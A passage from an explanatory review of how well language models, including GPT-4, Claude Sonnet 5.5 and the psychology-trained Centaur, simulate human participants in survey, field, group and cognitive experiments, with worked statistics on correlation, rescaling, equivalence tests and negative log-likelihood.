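OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano had the best Effect Consistency Score, at only 0.292. Its simulated effects had about the right average and spread, but they correlated with the human effects at only about 0.30. Dividing every simulated effect by the same number would not fix them, because the model makes some effects too large and others too small.

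Cui and colleagues' replication rates look much better than HumanStudy-Bench's results, but several differences between the studies could explain the gap. HumanStudy-Bench includes strategic games, which were the hardest domain, and most of its ten models are small or inexpensive. Cui and colleagues also adapted their materials for the models. Neither result is a general estimate of how often simulated experiments agree with human ones.

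### Validating a model together with its prompt

Liu and colleagues define a simulated participant as a model plus a specification, which includes the persona and any other instructions. They compare four specifications. The first gives the model only the task. The second tells it to take part as a human participant, the third adds characteristics such as age and gender, and the fourth adds a life story. These are the alignment scores of five of the ten models in the later version:

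| Model | Task only | Told to act as a participant | With demographics | With life story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.515 | 0.501 | 0.539 | 0.589 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.542 | 0.475 | 0.539 | 0.476 |
| Qwen3 Next 80b | 0.514 | 0.516 | 0.509 | 0.518 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.440 | 0.432 | 0.427 | 0.394 |
| GPT OSS 120b | 0.359 | 0.397 | 0.422 | 0.472 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 beats GPT OSS 120b by 0.08 when both receive only the task but loses by 0.08 when both receive a life story, so the ranking of the two models depends on what they are given.

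Richer personas did not reliably help. Across ten models, adding demographics to the role-playing instruction raised the score by 0.034 on average, but the true gain could be zero given the uncertainty over which studies to include. Adding a life story made almost no difference on average, because it improved agreement on 15 hypotheses and reduced it on 11. Even rewording a prompt without changing its information shifted the score by 0.013 to 0.133 in four tests.

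A researcher who has tested a model with one prompt can rely only on that combination of model and prompt. To claim that the model itself is valid, meaning that it works with any reasonable prompt, she needs to test a range of prompts and report how much the results vary, including the worst result.

### Searching for the best design

Liu and colleagues present their benchmark as a way to search for the best specification for each model. The search is useful, but the best specification's score overestimates how well it will do on new experiments. Suppose 40 specifications all have a true score of 0.46, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.04. The highest of the 40 measured scores will be about 0.55 on average, so a researcher who reports only that specification will claim an improvement of about 0.09 that doesn't exist.

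Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, tested how much simulated answers depend on the way a researcher sets up the simulation. He used data from 85 people who had filled in two questionnaires, one on whether people get what they deserve and one on gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. He then simulated their answers in 252 ways, varying the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic information, and whether the model saw the questions together or separately. Some configurations ranked people well, some reproduced the spread of answers and some reproduced the correlation between the questionnaires, but those that did well on one measure often did poorly on another, so the best configuration depends on which kind of agreement a researcher wants.

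Cummins also repeated one of Argyle and colleagues' studies of US political surveys with 66 alternative configurations, all of which a researcher could defend. The correlation between the human and simulated patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. If a researcher tried all 66 and published only the best result, 0.84, readers would have no way of knowing about the others.

A researcher should choose the design on one set of experiments, score it once on another, and report how many designs she tried. HumanStudy-Bench has only 12 studies, so splitting it in half would leave six for the final score, too few for a precise estimate. A set of experiments as large as Cui and colleagues' would suit this much better.

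Liu and colleagues' benchmark shows that the scoring rules matter as well. Gemini 3 Flash with demographics came first in the first version, scoring 0.497, but GPT-5 Nano with a life story came first in the later one. A mixture of all ten models scored about 0.26 in the first version, among the worst entrants, but 0.522 in the later one, where only one individual model did better. Between versions, the developers replaced a model and a study, screened the hypotheses and changed how they averaged the scores. Two test scores of 0.5 and 0.999 average 0.97 under the old method and 0.75 under the new one. The developers also changed the mixture so that a single model answered every task for a given simulated participant, whereas before, a different model could answer each task.

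### When the human result is wrong

Both batteries initially treated published results as the correct answers, but some published results are flukes. Suppose that only 60 of 100 published effects are real. A very accurate simulator might reproduce 90% of the real effects and 5% of the others, for a replication rate of 56%. A model that simply repeated the published conclusions would score 100%. A rate of 81% on such a battery could therefore be too high to have come from an accurate simulator.

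Effect sizes have a similar problem. Published effects are often exaggerated, and Cui and colleagues' models produced even larger ones, so the models probably overestimate the true effects by more than the comparison with published effects suggests. Hullman and colleagues credit Cui's team with at least interpreting its correlations in light of how well earlier human replications had agreed with the original studies.

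Saynova and colleagues' 14 studies allow a direct test, because 9 of them held up in Many Labs 2 and 5 did not. A good simulator should reproduce the 9 and fail to reproduce the 5. The published accuracy figures imply the following counts for two of the models, after the researchers excluded studies with too many unusable answers:

| Model and temperature | Reproduced, of the studies that held up | Reproduced, of the studies that failed |
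|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 0.5 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-4o, 1.0 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 4 |
| Mistral 7B, 1.0 | 5 of 7 | 1 of 4 |

At a temperature of 1.0, GPT-4o was better at reproducing findings that had failed to replicate in humans than findings that had replicated. Saynova and colleagues still consider the approach promising, citing Mistral 7B's F1 score of 77%, which combines the share of the model's positive results that are correct with the share of real effects it finds. But predicting that every study will replicate would score 78% on the same 11 studies. Mistral 7B does reject three of the four failed findings, all of which that prediction would get wrong, but with so few studies this could easily be chance.

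HumanStudy-Bench's later version avoids the problem by scoring only hypotheses that later evidence supports. If a model fails to match one of these, the model is probably wrong, not the original study. But this also removes the cases that would reveal false positives, so a model that always found the expected effect would score very well. To detect such a model, a battery also needs effects that did not appear in large, careful replications with human participants.

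## Predicting the effects found in 70 survey experiments

Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer published an archive of 70 survey experiments in *Nature* in 2026. The experiments had 119,330 participants in nationally representative samples of Americans, and the original researchers had preregistered every study. The archive includes enough null results to reveal whether a model predicts effects everywhere. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) count 156 comparisons in which the original researchers expected a difference, 93 of which showed no significant difference in the human data.

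### From simulated answers to predicted effects

In a typical survey experiment, some participants read a message, about vaccines or climate change, for example, and others don't. Everyone then answers the same questions.

Ashokkumar's team had GPT-4 answer as a representative mix of Americans in each condition, then subtracted one condition's average answer from the other's, so GPT-4 never had to state how large an effect would be. In the invented example below, answers range from 0 to 100.

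| | Simulated average | Simulated effect | Human effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 50 | | |
| Message A | 58 | +8 | +4 |
| Message B | 54 | +4 | +2 |
| Message C | 52 | +2 | +1 |

The simulated effects correlate perfectly with the human ones, but each is twice as large. A researcher could rely on this simulation to find out which message works best, but it will mislead her about whether message C is worth its cost.

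### How well the predictions tracked the results

GPT-4's predicted effects correlated with the observed ones at r = 0.81 across the 156 hypothesised comparisons, which come from 51 of the experiments. An early working paper on the archive, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported 0.85 across 476 effects. The two figures cover different sets of comparisons, so the lower one doesn't mean the result has weakened.

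If the effects follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.81 means that GPT-4 would put two randomly chosen effects in the right order about 80% of the time. Researchers usually have to choose between several treatments with the same aim, which is harder. Ashokkumar's team also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many treatments. The correlations across the 606 effects in these studies were lower, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

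OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 and has replaced it several times since. Its age helps with leakage, because many of the experiments came out after its training data ended. For studies that nobody had published or posted by then, the correlation stayed high, at 0.90 in the working paper, so memorised results can't explain the accuracy. Several models with public weights also predicted the archive's effects well, so the finding doesn't depend on GPT-4. In Stanford University's *Social science researchers use AI to simulate human subjects* (2025), Hewitt says that newer models are harder to check in this way, because their training data includes more recent studies and some of the models search the web. He suggests that researchers may need an archive of studies that have never been online.

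GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people. A smaller test gave a similar result. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts with the effects later observed in one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 evidently predicted much better than GPT-3.5, although a single experiment can't show how much better it is in general.

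In a commentary on the *Nature* paper, the researcher Steve Bickley notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. So the model and the forecasters made partly different mistakes, and a researcher who already has colleagues' forecasts can still gain from simulating the experiment with the model.

Accuracy was broadly similar across demographic groups, though some differences favoured white and Republican samples. Pew, by contrast, found especially large errors for Republicans when it used silicon samples to estimate opinions. The studies used different methods, but their findings are compatible, since a model can misjudge what a group thinks and still predict how a message will change the group's answers.

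### Effects about twice too large

GPT-4's predicted effects were around twice the size of the real ones, according to Bickley. Cui and colleagues' models also exaggerated effects.

Doubling an effect is a more serious error than it may sound. If the true effect is 4 points and the model predicts 8, it is off by 4 points, exactly as far as a prediction of no effect would be. Shao and colleagues measure this with a skill score, which compares the model's squared errors with those of predicting zero every time:

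skill = 1 − Σ (predicted − observed)² / Σ observed².

Perfect predictions score 1. Predicting zero for every effect scores 0, as does predicting twice the actual size of every effect. GPT-4's unadjusted predictions scored 0.10, so they were barely more accurate than predicting zero every time, despite the correlation of 0.81.

A simple rescaling removes most of this error. When Shao and colleagues multiplied GPT-4's predictions by a single factor, estimated each time from the other experiments, the skill score rose to 0.66. The two scores imply that the original predictions were about 1.9 times too large, which agrees with Bickley's figure. No single factor would have corrected the simulated effects in HumanStudy-Bench, however.

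The correction needs human results from comparable experiments, and a factor estimated for GPT-4 on American surveys may be wrong for another model, prompt or kind of study.

### When a prediction of zero passes the test

A correlation says nothing about whether a simulated effect has the right size. For this, researchers can use an equivalence test, which asks whether two effects are close enough to count as the same for a given purpose. The researcher first decides how large a difference she can tolerate, called the margin. She then calculates the difference between the simulated and human effects, with a 90% confidence interval. The simulation passes if the whole interval lies inside the margin, which is the case if

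|difference| + 1.645 × (standard error of the difference) < margin.

The factor 1.645 gives a 90% interval with 5% in each tail, so a simulation whose true error is as large as the margin will pass at most 5% of the time.

This seems a demanding test. But suppose that the "simulation" is a piece of paper with a zero on it. Its difference from the human result is just the human effect, and its only uncertainty is the human study's standard error. It therefore passes whenever

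|human effect| + 1.645 × (human standard error) < margin.

For example, suppose a message shifts people's answers by 0.05 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.05, which is roughly what 800 participants per condition would give. The margin is 0.20. Then

0.05 + 1.645 × 0.05 = 0.13,

which is less than 0.20, so the zero passes. So would any simulation with a large enough sample that predicted an effect between about −0.07 and +0.17. A model could predict that the message backfires, or that it works three times as well as it does, and the researcher could still report that simulated and human effects were equivalent.

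Whether the zero passes depends on both the size of the human effect and the precision of the human study:

| Human effect | Standard error | Effect + 1.645 standard errors | Zero prediction at a margin of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.13 | passes |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.23 | fails |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.21 | fails |

In the last row, the zero fails only because the human study is small. A simulation would have to come within 0.04 of the human result to pass, and a model that ignored the message could do so by chance. Shao and colleagues calculate that a human experiment needs at least 136 participants per condition before any independent simulation can pass at a margin of 0.20, and about 540 at a margin of 0.10. Simulating more participants doesn't help, because the uncertainty comes from the human study.

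All of these quantities come from the human study, so a researcher can work them out before running a simulation.

### GPT-4's 58 passes

In November 2026, Shao and colleagues applied this check to the predictions that Ashokkumar's team had released. They used a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, a conventional threshold for a small effect. GPT-4 passed on 58 of the 156 comparisons, while the zero prediction passed on 72. Their counts give this breakdown:

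| | Zero passes | Zero fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4 passes** | 42 | 16 | 58 |
| **GPT-4 fails** | 30 | 68 | 98 |
| **Total** | 72 | 84 | 156 |

Shao and colleagues also calculated the expected result for a model that ignores the treatment and whose predicted effects are only random noise of the same size as GPT-4's. Such a model would pass 61.4 comparisons on average, slightly more than GPT-4's 58. GPT-4's total is therefore no evidence that it responds to what participants read.

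The 42 comparisons that both GPT-4 and a prediction of zero effect passed don't count against GPT-4 either. The human effects were small and GPT-4's predictions were close enough, but these comparisons can't show whether a model understood the message or ignored it. The 30 comparisons that only the zero prediction passed count against GPT-4, because the human effects were close to zero and GPT-4 missed them. It probably missed many of them because it tends to exaggerate effects.

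The 16 passes where the zero prediction failed are the best evidence for GPT-4 in this analysis. A model whose predictions didn't depend on the treatment would average only 1.58 such passes, and the 95% confidence interval for the excess runs from 5.9 to 24.0, so GPT-4's predictions must reflect something real about the treatments. But 16 is only 19% of the 84 comparisons where a pass would have been informative. After Shao and colleagues rescaled the predictions, GPT-4 passed on 76 comparisons, including 22 where the zero prediction failed.

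Counting how often the model and the human data agree on significance has the same weakness. A prediction of zero is never significant, so always predicting zero agrees with the human data on the 93 comparisons (60%) where people showed no significant effect. GPT-4 agreed on 91 or 110, depending on how Shao and colleagues calculated its standard errors. If a replication study reports 60% agreement on such a collection, its model did no better than always predicting zero.

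The reanalysis is exploratory, and Shao and colleagues chose the margin long after the experiments were over. It also doesn't change the correlation. GPT-4 can tell strong treatments from weak ones, which someone who predicts zero every time can't do. The archive therefore supports using GPT-4 to rank treatments and using its rescaled predictions to estimate the size of their effects, but not using its raw predictions for those estimates.

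Hewitt told Stanford University that if he were designing a study on changing climate attitudes or increasing trust in vaccines, he would first simulate it and use the results to "augment my intuition". But he thinks that for most uses, researchers can't yet be confident that their case is close enough to those on which the model has been validated.

### Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two messages about climate change

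Shao and colleagues also ran a preregistered test of a recent model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, on two published experiments about social norms. Both experiments told people how many of their fellow citizens supported action on climate change. Many people underestimate this number, so the experiments tested whether learning it would change what people intended to do.

The first experiment, by Andre and colleagues, had 4,003 US participants. The message said that 79% of Americans think people in the United States should try to fight global warming, and the main outcome was how willing participants were to express their views publicly. The second, by Geiger and colleagues, had 3,361 participants in 11 countries who believed in climate change, and measured whether they intended to discuss it.

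Each simulated participant was a persona built from the answers one real person gave before receiving the message. Sonnet answered for each persona in two separate sessions, one with the message and one without. It recognised the US experiment in all 20 attempts when asked about it, but it didn't reproduce the published level of support.

The effects are in standard deviations of the human answers. The last column is the absolute human effect plus 1.645 standard errors, and a prediction of zero passes if that sum is below the preregistered margin of 0.10.

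| Outcome | People | Sonnet 5.5 | Zero prediction's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to express views (US) | 0.007 | 0.028 | 0.053 |
| Intention to discuss (11 countries) | 0.031 | 0.040 | 0.080 |
| Beliefs about the norm (US) | 0.351 | 0.065 | about 0.40 |

Sonnet passed the equivalence test on both intentions. It also passed one of two further tests of whether the effect on intentions depended on how wrong people had been beforehand. A prediction of zero effect would have passed all four tests. Two other models, Qwen and Gemma, also passed, even though they predicted that the US message would make people slightly less willing to speak up.

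Beliefs about the norm are a much better test, because the message did change them. It moved people's beliefs by 0.351 standard deviations and the beliefs Sonnet simulated by 0.065, less than a fifth as much, and the simulated change was too small for nearly everyone. People who had underestimated support by more should revise their beliefs by more, and Sonnet reproduced this difference between participants well. For each standard deviation by which someone's earlier estimate was lower, the message's effect on beliefs was 0.182 standard deviations larger among people and 0.162 larger in the simulation.

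A researcher who relied on this simulation would draw the wrong lesson, even though its numbers for intentions were correct. The human data show that people accepted the message but didn't change their plans, so correcting their false belief about the norm wasn't enough. The simulation suggests that the message did little to correct that belief. A researcher with the human data would next look for something besides beliefs that holds people back, while one with only the simulation would try to write a more convincing message.

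The error is also an underestimate, whereas GPT-4 overestimated effects on average. Halving the predicted effect would have improved the average prediction in the archive, but here it would reduce 0.065 to about 0.03 and make the prediction worse. Shao and colleagues had registered tests for exaggerated effects on intentions and found no exaggeration. The result on beliefs is less certain because they decided to emphasise it after seeing the data. But the answers of all five models given these questions shifted less than people's did, and one model's shifted slightly in the wrong direction.

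### Field experiments

Survey experiments measure what people say after reading something, while field experiments change something in people's lives, for example by giving them job training or a housing voucher, and measure what they do afterwards. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, tested GPT models on 276 papers published in leading economics journals between 2000 and 2024.

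Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, extracted each experiment's setting and conclusions from the paper. For every conclusion, it wrote two false alternatives, one with the direction reversed and one stating that there was no relationship. A GPT model then read the setting and chose among the three without simulating participants, 20 times for each conclusion. GPT-4o, the best of the models, was right 78% of the time on 1,261 conclusions when it first considered which factors would decide the outcome, and 75% of the time when it answered directly.

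Random guessing would score 33%. But journals tend to publish experiments that found an effect, so "no relationship" was probably seldom the correct answer, and guessing between the other two options would score closer to 50%. Chen and colleagues report no human forecasts, which would be the most useful comparison. They removed exact figures from the conclusions, so that "increases income by 30%" became "increases income". The 78% therefore covers only the direction of effects and can't be compared with a correlation between effect sizes.

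The method was right nearly every time on 71% of the individual conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%. When its answers were this consistent, they were right for about 80% of the conclusions, only slightly above its overall average.

Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to sensitive subjects such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Their regression only weakly supports this. For GPT-4o's most accurate setup, subject and tone together explained 1.7% of the variation in accuracy, which could easily be due to chance.

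They argue against memorisation because accuracy was highest on papers from 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended. This evidence is weaker than it would be in psychology because economists usually circulate their papers for years before a journal publishes them, so the training data may have included drafts with many of the 2024 results. Ashokkumar's team used a stricter criterion, whether anyone had published or publicly posted the study.

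### Experiments on groups

A model that predicts individual answers may still misjudge what happens when participants talk and decide together. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, simulated three foreign-policy experiments by Kertzer and colleagues. The first tested whether people take more risks when an epidemic policy is described in terms of deaths instead of lives saved. The second tested whether deaths make a military incident seem deliberate, and the third tested whether people like a proposal less if it comes from a rival country. The human participants decided alone, in groups of equals, or in groups where a leader had the final say.

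GPT-4o played each group member separately. In every round, the simulated members read the chat and chose whether to write, and at the end each gave a private answer. Across the three experiments and two types of group, the simulated effect had the same direction as the human one in five of six comparisons. In four of the six, the simulated and human effects also had the same classification as positive, negative or not significant.

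Six coin tosses would get at least five right about 11% of the time, so five out of six is weaker evidence than it may seem. The clearest success was the effect of the epidemic policy's wording, one of the most famous findings in psychology. The wording made both people and simulated participants take more risks in every setting. The clearest failure was the military incident. In groups of equals, deaths made people more inclined to see hostile intent but had no significant effect on the simulated groups. Their members kept returning to the phrase "without further information" in the scenario and concluded that they should wait for evidence.

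Zhu and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o could predict who would respond most strongly. They tested 108 combinations of treatment and personal characteristic among individual participants. The simulated and human results matched in 91 (84%), and in all of these neither was significant. The simulation reproduced none of the six significant patterns in the human data and produced 11 that the human data didn't show. Predicting "no difference" every time would have matched the human results in 102 of the 108 combinations.

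A simulated group can also do so well without a treatment that the treatment can add little. Shao and colleagues simulated an experiment in which five people each hold different facts and need to share them to make a good decision. An AI facilitator led human groups to mention 2.9 more facts. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 played all five members, groups without a facilitator already mentioned an average of 27.24 of the 30 facts. The facilitator could therefore add at most 2.76, and it added 1.02. The simulated members rarely kept what they knew to themselves, whereas people in such groups often do.

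## Centaur, a model trained on 160 psychology experiments

Researchers trained Centaur specifically to predict what people do in psychology experiments, whereas GPT-4 and Claude were built as assistants and later used as simulated participants. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) tested Centaur on far more experiments than most simulation studies cover, and concluded that it can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". Centaur predicts people's next choices well in most of those experiments, but when it has to produce a whole session by itself, its behavior can be quite unlike people's.

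### Psych-101 and the training

Centaur's training data, called Psych-101, covers 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. Binz and colleagues looked for experiments with public data on every choice and rewrote each experiment by hand as text. Each prompt contains one person's whole session, starting with the instructions and then giving each stimulus, the key the person pressed and the outcome. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2026) reproduces part of a session in which people learn which trees grow best in two gardens. The participant sees a tree with many leaves and few branches, presses J to reject it, and learns that planting it would have earned 50 points.

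Many of the experiments are bandit tasks, in which people choose repeatedly between slot machines and have to learn which pays best. Others test memory, choices between gambles, learning to sort objects into categories, or planning several steps ahead.

Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with public weights. They left its weights unchanged and added new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number, which they trained for about five days on a single processor. They trained the new weights only to reduce errors in predicting people's responses, not the text of the instructions.

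Llama's training data may have included some of these experiments. In *Centaur* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, the researchers looked for signs of memorised text and found none. But they checked only the text before each participant's first choice, so Llama could still have been trained on journal articles that describe the results.

### Negative log-likelihood

Binz and colleagues score a model by the probability, *p*, that it gave to each choice a person made. The score is the average negative log-likelihood, −ln(*p*), over all choices. Lower is better, and a perfect prediction scores 0.

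Suppose a person makes three choices between two machines, and the model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 to the options she picks. The score is

(0.105 + 0.223 + 1.609) / 3 = 0.65.

Giving both machines a probability of 0.5 every time would score ln 2, or 0.69. The model in the example favoured the correct machine two times out of three, but it gave the correct machine such a low probability the other time that its overall score was only slightly better than 0.69.

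### From new participants to new kinds of task

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. They then tried experiments that differed more and more from the training data:

- **A new cover story.** In the two-step task, a first choice affects which options come next. The training data described it as a search for treasure by spaceship, and the test used magic carpets.
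- **A new structure.** A bandit task called Maggie's farm has three options. The training data included bandit tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three.
- **A new domain.** People answered logical reasoning questions based on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Psych-101 contains no logical reasoning.

The table gives the negative log-likelihoods. The cognitive models are formulas that psychologists designed for particular kinds of task. The last column gives the score for assigning every option the same probability.

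| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 | varies |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| New structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| New domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | none | not reported |

On a typical choice by a new participant, Centaur assigned a probability of about 64% to the option the person chose, compared with 57% for the cognitive models. It predicted choices better than those models in all but one experiment. Binz and colleagues also report that it predicted well on six tasks outside the training data, including moral decisions and economic games.

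The comparison with Centaur put the cognitive models at a disadvantage, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. Psychologists usually fit a cognitive model to each participant separately, because people learn at different speeds. Binz and colleagues instead fitted one set of parameters to everyone, while Centaur could pick up a person's habits from the earlier part of the session.

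On Maggie's farm, the cognitive model also used parameters from a task with two options, and it did little better than a uniform guess. Llama is a more useful baseline. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) measures the share of the available information that a model captures,

(ln k − negative log-likelihood) / ln k,

where *k* is the number of options. By this measure Centaur captures 62% on Maggie's farm, but Llama already captures 44% without any training on Psych-101. With the new cover story, Centaur captures 26% and Llama 9%, so the training added about the same amount in both tests, 17 to 18 percentage points.

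General-purpose models can also do better than plain Llama when they are given background information about a task, without being trained on it. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tested this on the two-step task in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*. The models' predictions fitted human choices about as well as Centaur's, and some of the differences were not statistically significant.

The evidence is weakest for logical reasoning, the domain furthest from the training data. Centaur beat Llama there, but the comparison included no cognitive model. LSAT questions normally have five options, and a uniform guess among five scores 1.61, slightly better than Centaur's 1.65. Centaur may have done better than chance if some responses in this experiment were chosen from more than five options, but beating Llama isn't enough to show that.

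### Predicting the next choice and generating a session

In all of these tests, Centaur received a record of what the person had actually done up to that point and predicted only the next choice. A simulated participant has no such record, so it has to make the first choice itself and base each later one on its own earlier choices and their outcomes.

Namazova and colleagues show how different the two tasks are with a simple example. Suppose machine A pays out more often for the first 50 rounds and machine B for the next 50. An invented participant chooses A until round 55, notices the change and chooses B from then on. Now take a "model" that ignores rewards completely and predicts that she will repeat her last choice with a probability of 95%. It is wrong only once in 99 predictions, and its score is

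(98 × 0.051 + 1 × 2.996) / 99 = 0.08,

far better than the 0.69 for a uniform guess. But if the same model plays the game itself, it switches machines about once every 20 rounds, at moments that have nothing to do with the rewards. It scored well as a predictor because the participant's real choices put it right after its one mistake. When a model generates a session, nothing corrects it, and its own odd choices become the history for its later ones.

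Binz and colleagues ran Centaur unaided on three tasks. One was the horizon task, in which people choose between two machines and have either one or six free choices left. With six left, it is worth trying the less familiar machine because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur earned an average of 54.12 points and people earned 52.78. The two averages passed an equivalence test with a margin of 3 points, but that margin is slightly more than one standard deviation of the human scores (2.90), so the test would tolerate large differences. Centaur also explored about as much as people did. In the two-step task, it reproduced the mixture of strategies found among human participants.

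The third task asked participants to predict the decisions of either people or an artificial agent. Centaur predicted people's decisions with 64% accuracy and the agent's with 35%, in line with the original human study. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives 64% as Centaur's accuracy "across a series of psychological experiments", but the figure comes from this one task.

### Where generated sessions went wrong

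Namazova and colleagues used three tasks to test how well models predict people's choices and how well they generate choices unaided. In the first, a reversal learning task, one machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swap after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama did. But when Centaur played the game itself, on average it shifted only weakly toward the newly better machine. In some runs it kept choosing the original machine to the end, and in others it switched back and forth seemingly at random. Llama's own sessions showed a more realistic reversal.

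The choices that the models had to predict in this task came from a formula, not from people. The Rescorla–Wagner model keeps an estimate *V* of what each machine pays and updates it after every reward *r*:

V ← V + α(r − V).

Namazova and colleagues set the learning rate α to 0.5, so a reward of 1 raises a machine's estimate from 0.5 to 0.75. If the other machine's estimate is still 0.5, the formula then picks the machine with the higher estimate 65% of the time. The test therefore doesn't measure how far Centaur is from human data. Centaur's result is still a failure, because people and animals reliably change their choices within several rounds of such a swap, and Centaur had trained on a similar task.

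The other two tasks used human data. In the horizon task, Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as the cognitive model did. But in the sessions it generated, the number of choices left did not have its usual effect, and the share of good choices didn't rise over the six free choices as it does among people. This partly conflicts with Binz and colleagues' result. They found that Centaur earned a realistic number of points, which a simulation can do even if its pattern across rounds is wrong, but they also found realistic exploration, using a different measure.

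In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people have to discover from feedback whether to sort cards by color, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur's training data didn't include this test. It made many more errors than people did, both by sticking to the old rule and by abandoning the right one. The cognitive model was better than Centaur at both prediction and generation.

These failures matter when researchers try out experiments on Centaur, as Binz and colleagues suggest, to find the designs with the largest effects or to estimate how many participants a study needs. A researcher planning a horizon study from Namazova and colleagues' simulated sessions would have expected the horizon to have no effect.

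### Removing the instructions

Centaur may predict well partly because many people's choices follow patterns, such as a tendency to repeat their last choice or to alternate. Xie and Zhu (2025) tested this in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* by removing either the task or the history of choices from the prompt. Centaur still beat the cognitive models without the task, but did worse than them on some tasks without the history.

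Liu and Ding went further on the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. They tried three changes to the prompt:

| Prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| No instructions, but the record of each round remains | Better than the cognitive models on all four tasks |
| Instructions replaced by an order always to answer J | Better than the cognitive models on all four tasks |
| Only the sequence of keys pressed | Better than the cognitive models on two of four tasks |

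Centaur did best with the original prompt on every task, so it made some use of the rest of the text. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions.

The instruction to answer J is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the prompt still contained the choices of a real participant who often pressed other keys. After a few rounds, a good model should predict that this person will keep ignoring the instruction. Centaur was also trained only to predict what people do, not to follow instructions. The prompts containing only the key presses are more informative because they show how much of a good score can come from the sequence alone.

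This is a serious problem for someone who wants simulated participants. Experimenters often change a sentence in the instructions and measure what happens. If a model's predictions depend mainly on earlier choices, the change may have too little effect. A generated session also starts with no earlier choices, and Xie and Zhu found Centaur weaker in that situation.

Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who was not involved in either study, told Live Science that Liu and Ding had done enough to "shift the burden of proof". He added that they had tested only four tasks and had not refuted the broader research programme.

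### Whether a simulated participant has to explain anything

Much of the criticism of Centaur concerns a different claim, that it is a step towards a unified theory of the mind. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) object that Centaur contains no account of how people think. A theory of memory, for instance, rules out people remembering long lists better than short ones, whereas Centaur would learn that pattern if it were in the data.

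A researcher who only wants realistic answers may not mind. Namazova and colleagues compare an ideal simulated participant to AlphaFold, a program that is useful because it correctly predicts the shapes of proteins, even though it doesn't model how they fold. But without a theory that limits what Centaur can do, researchers have less reason to trust it in experiments unlike those it has been tested on. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, report that it behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment or when given absurd instructions.

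Orr and colleagues also raise a practical difficulty in comparing Centaur with people. In a go/no-go task, people see one signal after another and must quickly press a key or hold back. Centaur instead receives a written record of the task, and nobody has given the same text to human participants. If Centaur's behavior differs from people's, the cause may be a flaw in the model, or the text may have turned the experiment into a different task.

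### Centaur on SimBench

Centaur's results on outside test batteries are also mixed. In BehaviorBench, it ranked second on populations but 18th of 20 on individuals. Hu and colleagues reported that it scored 8.54 points on SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the split in a group's answers. That is about half the score of the general-purpose version of the same Llama model. Binz and colleagues also trained a smaller version of Centaur, called Minitaur, in the same way.

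| | Base Llama | After training on Psych-101 | Instruction-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 1.21 | 8.54 (Centaur) | 16.56 |
| 8 billion parameters | 4.12 | 14.50 (Minitaur) | −0.15 |

Training on Psych-101 improved both base models, so something from the experiments carried over to SimBench's surveys and judgments. But Centaur's predictions were still far from human answers. About 31 in 100 people would have to change their answers to match Centaur's predictions, compared with 35 in 100 for a uniform guess. Minitaur beat Centaur on SimBench, although Binz and colleagues had found Minitaur less reliable on new experiments.

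The instruction-tuned models had an advantage because they stated percentages, while Centaur and Minitaur did not. A researcher who can choose how to ask would still predict survey answers better with the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama than with Centaur.

### Many tasks of few kinds

The 160 experiments are not a random sample of everything psychologists study, so they don't support a broad claim about Centaur's average accuracy. Binz and colleagues could include only experiments that work as text and have public data on every choice. They acknowledge that Psych-101 consists largely of learning and decision-making, with most participants from Western, educated and rich populations. They hoped to add social psychology, economic games and the study of language later, along with information about each participant's age, personality and income, which are the subjects and personas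 that most users of silicon samples care about.

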